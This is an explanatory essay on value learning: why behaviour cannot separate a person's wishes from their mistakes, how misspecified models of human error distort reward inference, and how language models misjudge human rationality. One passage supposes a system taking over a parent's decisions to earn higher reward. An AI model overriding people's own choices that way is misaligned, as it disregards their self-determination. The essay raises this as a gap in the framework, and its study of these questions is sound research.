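Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives satisfies this equation for every R. The parent's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to be home by six, wanting never to get home, and wanting to collect parking tickets.

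A system that doesn't know R might still hope to find a policy that is reasonably good whatever R turns out to be. A second theorem limits this hope. The regret of a policy is the best achievable score under the person's reward function minus the policy's own score. For any policy π the system follows,

largest regret of π ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy

where both sides allow every possible reward function.

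This is because every reward function has an opposite, in which every reward changes sign. The largest possible regret is the gap between the best and worst achievable scores under some reward function. The system's regret under that function is the best score minus its own score. Under the opposite function, its regret is its original score minus the original worst score. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

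For example, suppose a system must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 point and the other worth −1, without knowing which is which. Pressing the wrong button scores 2 points less than pressing the right one, so the maximum regret is 2. Tossing a coin scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1, half the maximum.

Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret theorem for a system whose reward signal may be corrupted. The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 and published the referees' reports. One referee saw little novelty in the regret theorem and thought the paper's important contribution was its argument about simplicity.

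### Three degenerate readings

Suppose the parent faces only heavy or light traffic and can only leave work early or late. The parent leaves early in heavy traffic and late in light traffic. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three readings that fit any policy. The table shows the parent's rewards under each reading.

| Traffic | Action | What the parent does | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |
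|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Leave early | ✓ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Heavy | Leave late | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | Leave early | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | Leave late | ✓ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the indifferent reading, the parent wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour without using the rewards. In the greedy reading, the parent wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the anti-greedy reading, the parent wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

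All three predict the parent's behaviour perfectly, but a helpful system would act very differently under each. If the parent is indifferent, the system has no reason to do anything. If the parent is greedy, it should protect every habit, including any that the parent would call a mistake. If the parent is anti-greedy, it should stop the parent from leaving early when traffic is heavy.

None of these readings includes the goal of getting home by six. Any reading that includes it has an opposite, in which the parent wants to get home after six but plans so badly that they keep arriving on time.

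### Why simplicity does not choose between them

A preference for simple explanations seems the obvious way to exclude these readings. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy. A program that has the policy needs only a few more instructions to build a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that picks the highest reward, which is a short loop in most programming languages. So if the shortest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and these conversions add at most 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

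This theorem applies to any language in which the conversions are short, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a "reasonable" language. As with Solomonoff's prior, someone could reverse the result by designing a language that expresses the sensible reading of human behaviour as the single character "0" and makes every other reading extremely long.

The opposite of a pair costs little too. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then does what p would do. Giving −p the reversed reward function −R reverses the sign twice, so

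−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In a reasonable language, the pair (−p, −R) is therefore about as simple as (p, R), although it attributes the opposite wishes to the person.

A strict simplicity prior would still penalize any extra instructions for the reversal. If they took 10 bits, the original pair would be about 1,000 times more probable. But the theorem doesn't establish which pair is shorter. Engineers often describe a task as minimizing costs instead of maximizing rewards, and a program for the parent could also store a list of costs and choose the lowest. A system that mistook that list for the parent's reward function and tried to maximize it would work against the parent.

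Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time doesn't penalize the indifferent pair, because its planner only runs the policy. The greedy pair looks slower, since its planner has to run the policy once for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a slightly longer planner could recognize this kind of reward function and run the policy only once. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three readings in the table but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the parent is indifferent in heavy traffic and greedy in light traffic.

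The closest equivalent of a simplicity prior in machine learning is regularization. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a less formal version of the argument, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah thinks it suggests, but does not prove, that regularization would fail too.

### Is the sensible reading really longer?

The theorem implies that degenerate readings are close in length to the shortest, but readings that are close in this sense can still differ greatly in probability. A pair 100 bits longer than another gets only about 10⁻³⁰ times as much weight. If the sensible reading were the shortest of all, the prior could give it vastly more weight than the three in the table. If it were 200 bits longer than the shortest, the prior would give the degenerate ones vastly more weight. A NIPS referee made a related complaint about the submitted version, which gave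 no upper limit on the constant.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that the sensible reading is well above the minimum. They conjecture this and give three informal arguments for it.

One is that human error is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, people first thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the amount they then offered for goods depended on those digits. A sensible reading has to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It therefore contains a measure of how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, whereas in the degenerate readings that shortfall is the same for every choice.

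Judgements of rationality also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of differences between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person, whose answers about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. A particular sensible reading would therefore reflect who made the judgement as well as the person being judged.

Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that separates wishes from mistakes.

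These arguments show that the sensible reading is long, but they don't settle whether it is longer than the alternatives. Human behaviour is very complicated, so any program that reproduces it will be long. If the brain has fairly separate processes for wanting and planning, the shortest program for behaviour might already contain the division that people find sensible. The failure to find a simple procedure is also weak evidence, since physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws either. The variation in judgements is harder to answer, because two observers who know exactly the same behaviour can disagree about which parts are mistakes. The conjecture is plausible, but the conclusion about the three degenerate readings depends on it. The problem of opposite readings remains even if the conjecture is false, because every sensible pair has an opposite of similar length.

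### Why more observation cannot help

Compatible pairs predict the same action in every situation, so no observation of what a person does can favour one over another. If a Bayesian observer initially thinks one pair is three times as likely as another, the odds will still be 3 to 1 after a million observations. Closing a road would distinguish the two reward functions in the depot example, but it can't distinguish compatible pairs, because the policy they share already includes what the person would do if the road were closed.

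Physics also has theories that no observation can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory, because both give the same forecasts. But a system that tries to satisfy a person's preferences may act very differently depending on which account of them it accepts, even if the accounts give the same forecasts. A commenter on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning, who may want the coffee or may be failing to drink less. The commenter also points out that a system could treat not taking heroin as a mistake, since someone who tried it might then behave as though they wanted it.

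Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to another of David Hume's arguments, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. On their account, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They put the same point in terms of probability. To calculate how likely a policy is for someone with reward function R, an observer must average over possible planners:

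P(π | R) = sum over p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior over planners, P(p), this quantity is undefined.

The comparison needs care, because what a person wants seems to be a fact about their psychology. A designer makes an "ought" judgement when deciding that a system should serve one part of the person and correct another. For example, a psychologist could fully describe how a smoker's craving and wish to quit affect their behaviour without deciding which one a health app should support.

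### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a person's values or mistakes. Observation alone cannot establish these premises. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong describes them as part of the definition of a person's reward function rather than evidence about it. Formally, adding one is the same as changing the prior over pairs of reward functions and decision procedures that observation can't separate.

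The post tests the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Suppose someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Under the assumption, this person prefers the sword. But they might still be completely anti-rational, because they could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail so badly at lying that they tell the truth.

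Watching the person try to get the sword makes this reading less attractive, because it now has to include a more complicated planner, one that pursues objects competently but lies incompetently. Armstrong points out that simplicity can help at this stage, especially if the experiment is repeated with variations. So despite the impossibility result, we can still use simplicity in value learning to choose between the readings that remain once a normative assumption has given some of the behaviour a meaning.

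The assumption about regret also has exceptions. For example, people may hide their disappointment when a beloved but formal relative gives them a present. A designer who lists all the exceptions needs a complicated theory of regret, so simplicity becomes much less helpful. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Armstrong later proposed collecting many small preferences, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The system would then combine them in stages, starting with people's judgements about how to treat their other preferences.

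### Asking people what they want

Inferring the parent's wishes from traffic data seems strange when the system could ask. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason to learn from people's feedback instead of demonstrations.

However, speaking is also behaviour, so the policy in the theorem already includes every answer the parent would give. If the parent says "I want to be home by six", then under the anti-greedy reading, saying so is one more thing the parent wanted to avoid. The system has to assume that people's statements tend to be true before it can use them as evidence of what they want.

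That is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, and people rely on it constantly, but it is hard to say when it fails. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong considers training a system on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths. The labels are also human statements, so the designer would be trusting some statements to correct others. This may still work well, because people can often recognize someone else's dishonesty, but it makes the labellers' judgement part of the definition of what the speaker wants.

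### Agreement about mistakes

People often agree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests there is something for them to agree about. The same post compares three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented rather than insulted them. In the third, the seller again compliments or insults them, but the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the first response a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. The offer could change by the same amount in all three, so the judgement depends on a view about which influences should matter to people.

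Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people who agree about such cases must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong attributes the agreement to empathy. Evolution has given people similar ways of interpreting one another, so these interpretations feel like plain facts. A system that didn't interpret people in these ways could predict them perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational.

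A commenter called Veedrac objected that preferences are real even if the functions that represent them are arbitrary. Similarly, someone could invent a temperature scale on which hotter objects have lower numbers, but some objects would still be hotter than others. On this view, the theorem shows only that there are many ways to write preferences down.

The analogy is a good reply to the claim that preferences are unreal, but the practical problem remains. Scientists can tell which way a temperature scale runs because they can compare it with things like melting ice. A value-learning system needs similar reference points, and the theorem shows that behaviour alone can't supply them.

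A few uncontroversial assumptions about what people want can probably rule out the most absurd readings of their behavior, but they don't settle whether the coffee drinker wants to drink less. In the discussion below Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a commenter describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Assuming that they didn't want to be stabbed excludes the indifferent and anti-rational readings, along with many others. Armstrong agreed that any particular reading is easy to exclude, but thought so many would remain that a designer would end up writing the correct reward function by hand. The commenter doubted that many harmful readings would remain, but neither of them had a way to count them.

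A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes a more general assumption, an "evolutionary prior" that favours planners that would earn high rewards for a wide range of wishes. Suppose a planner chooses once between two actions whose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The greedy planner scores 2/3 on average, one that ignores the rewards scores 1/2, and the anti-greedy planner scores 1/3. The prior would therefore favour the greedy reading, in which people never make mistakes, over the indifferent and anti-greedy ones. A preference for simple reward functions would count against the greedy reading, because its reward function contains the whole policy. The result would depend on how much weight the designer gave each preference, which the person's behaviour can't determine.

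### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so a system might learn more from how a person reaches a decision. The theorem assumes that the observer does not have this information.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want to win money, and call because her cards lead her to expect a win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence leads her to expect a loss. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. Someone who could see her reasoning could tell which one was hers.

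But that person would have to know that one variable in the procedure stands for Alice's chance of winning and another for Bob's behaviour. Brain activity isn't labelled in this way. Researchers could try to work out what it represents by asking people what they feel while recording it, but this again relies on people's statements.

Even a complete and labelled procedure can leave the question open. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another. Pressing the switch again reverses the change. Perhaps the agent always wanted to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Knowledge of real brains would be far more detailed, which may make some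 interpretations much more natural, but designers would still have to decide which changes in a person are manipulation and which are legitimate changes of mind.

### Acting without a single answer

A system that only predicts or imitates people doesn't have to separate their wishes from their mistakes, because every combination of the two that fits their behavior gives the same predictions. But without that separation, it can't identify which of a person's habits to improve on.

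Researchers have also tried to draw useful conclusions without identifying a single explanation for behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take when its past behaviour leaves its model of the world uncertain. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces exact recovery of a reward function with a weaker goal, "strategic identifiability". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) suggests looking for robust reward functions, which would still lead to the desired behaviour if a system optimized them in a different environment.

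These approaches still need assumptions about the planner. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* assumes that the observed player chooses almost optimally, in a specified way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still learning and finds that assuming their average regret shrinks towards zero isn't generally enough to recover their full preferences, because their choices may reveal too little about how they rank the worse options. It obtains general guarantees by assuming Boltzmann rationality, a stronger assumption about how often people choose each option. A method can still return a precise answer when such an assumption is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward function it recovers is then still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

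The regret theorem shows that when a system faces two opposite readings, R and −R, a slight presumption that people tend to pursue what they want is enough to choose the right action. If the system gives R and −R equal probability, every gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so every action has an expected value of zero. If it gives R a probability of 60 per cent, the expected value of each action is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times its value under R. The values are smaller, but the actions rank in the same order as if the system were certain of R.

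Less extreme disagreements are harder. If the coffee drinker might either enjoy coffee or wish to quit, offering information about caffeine could be useful in both cases, but hiding the coffee would be useful only if they wish to quit. When the stakes are low, a system can often find an action that is useful in both cases, but sometimes every available action is bad under some plausible reading of the person's behavior.

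Even the correct reward function wouldn't determine how a system should treat people. Suppose a parent really does want to be home by six and manages it eight days out of ten. A system that took over the parent's decisions might manage all ten, and so earn a higher reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this consequence and note that their framework doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

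*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all. It argues that people have limited cognitive resources, hold some values that they can't measure on a common scale, and construct many preferences as they go along. If the coffee drinker has never decided how much health matters compared with pleasure, there may be no correct reward function to find. The system would then have to leave the question open or help the person answer it, and a method that always returns a single reward function would hide that need.

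## Assumptions about human error and human preference data

A system that learns what people want needs a model of their mistakes, because behaviour alone can't separate their wishes from how well they choose. The most common model is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / (sum over all options b of e^(βU(b)))

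U(a) is the value of option a to the person, and β, the temperature parameter, measures how consistently they choose. They choose at random if β is 0 and almost always choose the best option if β is very large. In a series of decisions, the value of an action includes the rewards the person can expect later.

### A dessert that someone regrets

Suppose someone can have dessert on ten evenings, takes it on eight, and regrets it every time. With two options, the formula gives the odds of taking the dessert as e^(β × difference in value). The observed odds are 4 to 1, so if β is 1, the inferred value of the dessert is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than that of abstaining, regardless of the regret.

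For any positive β, the model assumes that people more often choose the option they value more. It can therefore represent an occasional lapse, but not a mistake that someone makes most of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's errors are systematic, and that repeated bad choices mislead a learner that treats errors as random.

More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose it compares two hypotheses, that the dessert is better by 1.39 and that abstaining is better by 1.39. Each dessert multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 4, and each abstention divides them by 4. After ten evenings with eight desserts, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. After 100 evenings with 80 desserts, they are about 10³⁶ to 1.

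A model of short-sightedness gives a different answer. Suppose the dessert gives 3 units of pleasure now and 4 units of discomfort later, so its full value is −1. If the person counts later discomfort at only 40 per cent when choosing, the dessert seems worth 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, and they take it about 80 per cent of the time. A system that knows about the pleasure but assumes the person counts later discomfort in full will infer only 1.6 units of discomfort and recommend the dessert.

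The system doesn't need to know the exact strength of the bias. If it assumes that the person counts later costs at 50 per cent of their true size, it infers a cost of 3.2 and a full value of −0.2, and correctly advises against the dessert. If it assumes 60 per cent, it gets a value of about 0.3, which has the wrong sign but is closer to the truth than 1.4.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found a similar pattern in simulated decision problems, including a driving task. Assuming Boltzmann errors when the simulated person was short-sighted led to very poor inferences. Assuming the right kind of bias often gave much better inferences, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

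### Ten choices or one habit

The figure of 4,096 to 1 also depends on treating each evening as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose someone eats at the same café ten times, and each visit is twice as likely if they love the food as if they don't. If the visits are independent given the person's tastes, the odds multiply, and the ten visits favour the hypothesis that they love the food by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. But if they decided once and then went back out of habit, the other nine visits would have happened whether or not they loved the food, and all ten together favour that hypothesis by only 2 to 1.

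If the learner began with odds of 100 to 1 against the hypothesis, it would end with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour if the visits were independent, but 50 to 1 against if they came from one habit. There are also intermediate cases. If the person reconsidered twice after the original decision, the ten visits contain three real choices, and the evidence from those choices favours the hypothesis by 8 to 1.

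If a person chooses a restaurant once and then eats there ten times out of habit, a learner that assumes the choices are independent counts one decision ten times. Assuming only exchangeability, which is weaker, wouldn't solve the problem, since ten copies of one decision are also exchangeable. Testing the learner's predictions wouldn't reveal the error either, because a habit is good evidence of where the person will eat tomorrow.

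### Which errors about people matter

A model is misspecified when the true process is not among the hypotheses the learner can consider. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, notes that the standard models of human behaviour are misspecified in most applications. Designers therefore need to know which errors in these models do the most damage.

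Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat this as a mathematical problem. A person with reward function R behaves according to some true model g. The learner assumes a different model, f, and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour:

f(R′) = g(R)

The distance between R′ and R is then measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

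Assuming the wrong temperature can be harmless. If the person in the dessert example has a β of 2, the true difference in value is about 0.69 instead of 1.39. A learner that assumes a β of 1 doubles every reward but keeps their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, and that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes very little loss.

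However, this result requires the same temperature for every choice. Suppose someone chooses holidays carefully, with a β of 2, and desserts carelessly, with a β of 1. If they choose their favourite option in each 80 per cent of the time, a learner that assumes a single temperature will estimate that the two preferences are equally strong, although the dessert preference is twice as strong.

Errors about how much people discount the future can be far worse. Suppose a learner assumes that people multiply a reward's value by 0.99 for each step they wait. It could add a bonus of 990 for entering a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later without changing its predictions, because the delayed penalty is worth 990 and cancels the bonus. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, and each visit earns a spurious 10 points. With a bonus and penalty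 a thousand times larger, each visit would earn 10,000 points, and going in and out of the café could outweigh everything the person cares about.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, which they consider very large. The result holds for both Boltzmann rationality and the assumption that people choose perfectly. Rewards that cancel over time are a harmless ambiguity when the learner's model is exactly right, but dangerous when the model is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), addresses ambiguity and misspecification together.

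A small mistake about how the world works has the same effect. If the chance of winning a raffle is 1 per cent, a bonus of 99 for winning and a penalty of 1 for losing cancel out on average. If the chance is 2 per cent, each ticket earns a spurious point on average, and the learner could again make the bonus and penalty arbitrarily large.

Small errors in observed behaviour can matter too. Someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who does so 49.9 per cent of the time, but the two have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards can rule out such confusions. Their measure of error ignores the strength of preferences, so it treats confusing these two people as the largest possible error, even though neither would lose much by getting the wrong drink. They acknowledge that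 a weaker measure might allow some guarantees. Restricting the reward functions the learner considers might also help, as long as the true one remains among them.

### A more hopeful result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins with a negative result. In its example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and tends to choose higher numbers when a hidden parameter θ is high. The learner assumes that the person makes Boltzmann errors. The real person differs from this assumption in only one way: if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann formula predicts to choose a number in one extremely narrow range.

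If the range is narrow enough, the person and the model behave almost identically overall. But suppose the range surrounds 0.7 and the learner sees the person choose exactly 0.7. The learner infers that θ is high, while someone who knew about the quirk would infer that θ is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this can always be found when actions are continuous, but they consider it unlikely in practice because it has to occur at exactly the actions in the data.

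They then prove that under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. Under these conditions, halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the squared error in the reward.

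The main condition is roughly that once a rising reward for one option makes an action less attractive, raising that reward further never makes the action more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't lead them to choose vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

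The paper also shows that, for short-sighted people, the error in the human model is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. This limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 20. A model could have an error that large by giving each of the person's actual choices a probability of about one in 500 million.

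This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that no error in the discount factor is safe. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function within a limited family that excludes arbitrary additions like the café bonus. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems the data don't identify a single reward function. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

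Hong and colleagues tested their result on small grids and on the video game Lunar Lander. In the grid tests, simulated people were short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their movements. For Lunar Lander, the team collected attempts by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then trained a program to imitate these players and blended it with a nearly optimal player to produce models of human play that varied in accuracy. The more human behaviour a model contained, the more accurately the learner using it inferred where the players were trying to land.

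This evidence is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The blending also moved the model directly towards real human behaviour. Researchers who correct one bias but miss another might not get such steady improvement.

### Comparisons between responses

Developers of language models often collect preferences by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which r(A) is the score of response A:

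P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

If people prefer A to B in 80 per cent of comparisons, the formula gives A a score about 1.39 higher than B, the same difference as in the dessert example. Everyone might prefer A slightly and choose it 80 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent of people might always choose A while the rest always choose B. A standard reward model gives the same scores in both cases because it treats all the comparisons as independent draws from one source. In the second case, a system that always produces A will disappoint the same fifth of people every time.

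*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as who they are. In its example, students ask about paying for college, and information about Pell Grants (US government aid for low-income students) matters a great deal to a minority of them and little to the rest.

Suppose that 20 per cent of students gain 10 units from a response that includes this information, the other 80 per cent gain 1 unit from a shorter response that leaves it out, and neither group gains anything from the other response. The average benefit is 2 units for the response with the information and 0.8 for the shorter one. But each comparison records only which response a student preferred, not how much it mattered to them, so the reward model gives the higher score to the shorter response, which 80 per cent of comparisons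 favour.

When there are many possible responses, training on comparisons ranks them as a Borda count does, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that this usually gives too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes. A student who finds a response slightly better than all the others contributes as much to its score as a student whose ability to afford college depends on that response.

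The result also depends on who makes the comparisons. If students with low incomes are 20 per cent of users but only 5 per cent of the people comparing responses, the shorter response will win 95 per cent of comparisons. Its score will then exceed the longer response's by ln 19, or about 2.94, instead of 1.39, although no student's preferences have changed.

Sometimes no set of scores can represent the group. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as follows:

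| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of people prefer response A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To fit these results, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2, which is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons, the model fits best when it gives all three responses the same score. A developer who saw only the scores would think people didn't care which response they got, although everyone has a definite order of preference.

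*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) measures the statistical uncertainty in rewards learned from people whose feedback differs. This is useful, but it doesn't determine how a system should treat the students who need information about grants. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

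### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Language models can also absorb assumptions about human decisions from their training, without anyone choosing a formula. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. They compared the models' predictions with people's real choices and with a rule of always taking the gamble with the highest expected value (average payoff).

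When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule and at about 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to people's actual choices.

Part of this gap could come from how the researchers asked the question. A forecaster who thinks that 60 per cent of people will choose a gamble should predict that gamble every time they are asked what one person will choose. Their predictions would look more consistent than they believe people are. But the researchers also asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble, and the correlation with the rule fell only slightly. Departing from expected value also isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who takes a certain $5 over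 a 50 per cent chance of $11 may dislike risk.

Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices. In an earlier psychological experiment, people ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the decision maker liked a certain item. For example, someone who takes one sweet instead of two others probably likes it a lot, while someone who takes one electric shock instead of two others may just want fewer shocks. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

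People in that experiment judged others as if those others were almost perfectly rational, so GPT-4o's inferences about people were closer to human judgements than its predictions were to human behaviour. A user might find an assistant's explanation of someone's choices convincing because both user and assistant underestimate how often people act against their own interests.

Later tests have found similar problems. Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues asked five models to play Guess the Number, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to get closest to a fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and everyone else chooses at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone else works this out, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads towards 0. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Daily Star's *AI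 overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

The researchers recreated 16 earlier experiments with human players and told the models who their opponents were. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models adjusted to these descriptions, choosing numbers close to 0 against people at game theory conferences and much higher numbers against first-year students. But they still expected people to reason further than they do, and often lost as a result.

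*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested newer models as "digital twins", which are meant to answer questions as particular people would. One task tested for probability matching. Suppose a card is red 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always guesses red is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who matches the probability, by guessing red on a random 70 per cent of turns, is right only 58 per cent of the time. All the models chose the better strategy, but only 30 per cent of the people did.

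The models differed more on other biases. Of 16 effects found in the human data, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 and Gemma 4 31B only 5. All the models except DeepSeek V4-Flash reversed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it.

More capable models don't reliably simulate people better. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano simulated people better than the larger GPT-4.1, and extended reasoning did not improve GPT-5's simulations. The paper suggests that larger models may produce answers that are too rational and too similar to one another. Prompts informed by theories of human behaviour improved the simulations by 2.55 points on average, but made the simulated attitudes slightly less accurate.

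Several other studies examine the choices that models make for themselves, which are only indirect evidence of what models expect from people. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before answering pushed models towards choosing the option with the highest expected value. A model prompted to act mildly afraid never gambled. Fear makes people more cautious too, but much less drastically. Asking a model to be more emotional can therefore replace one inaccurate picture of people with another.

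*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and found that reasoning models were closer to rational choice than conversational ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as forecasts, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. These differences make it risky to assume that every language model represents human error in the same way. Much stronger models are now available, so developers would need to repeat such tests on the system they plan to use.

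### Why researchers keep using simple models

Boltzmann rationality has some advantages over the assumption that people choose perfectly. If a driver makes one wrong turn, a learner that allows no errors must give the driver's true destination a probability of zero, while a Boltzmann learner only lowers its probability somewhat. People's errors also show how strongly they prefer something. A perfect chooser would always take the better dessert, however small the difference, but a Boltzmann chooser would take it less often when it was only slightly better.

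The formula is also easy to use because it describes human error with a single number, and a computer can fit the rewards by making small adjustments that increase the probability of the observed choices. Hong and colleagues note that researchers prefer this approach for large problems because it scales better than methods that track a probability for every possible reward function.

It often works well enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have successfully used inferred reward functions to predict drivers' paths and guide self-driving vehicles in new environments. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a language model learned to explain people's choices between gambles mainly by calculating expected values and allowing for risk aversion. This fits the results of Liu and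 colleagues better than it might seem to, because people can depart far from expected value and still follow a fairly simple rule that includes a dislike of risk.

A more complicated model of human error gives a learner more ways to explain behaviour as a mistake, which makes it harder to identify what the person wants. Hong and colleagues cite work by Rohin Shah and others, who tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

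But describing decision errors in a little more detail can help. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) jointly estimated the preferences and decision errors of language models playing strategic games. On most measures, this worked better than assuming that the models planned perfectly and almost never chose at random. The paper warns that in other settings, a player's mistaken expectations about opponents could look like a preference.

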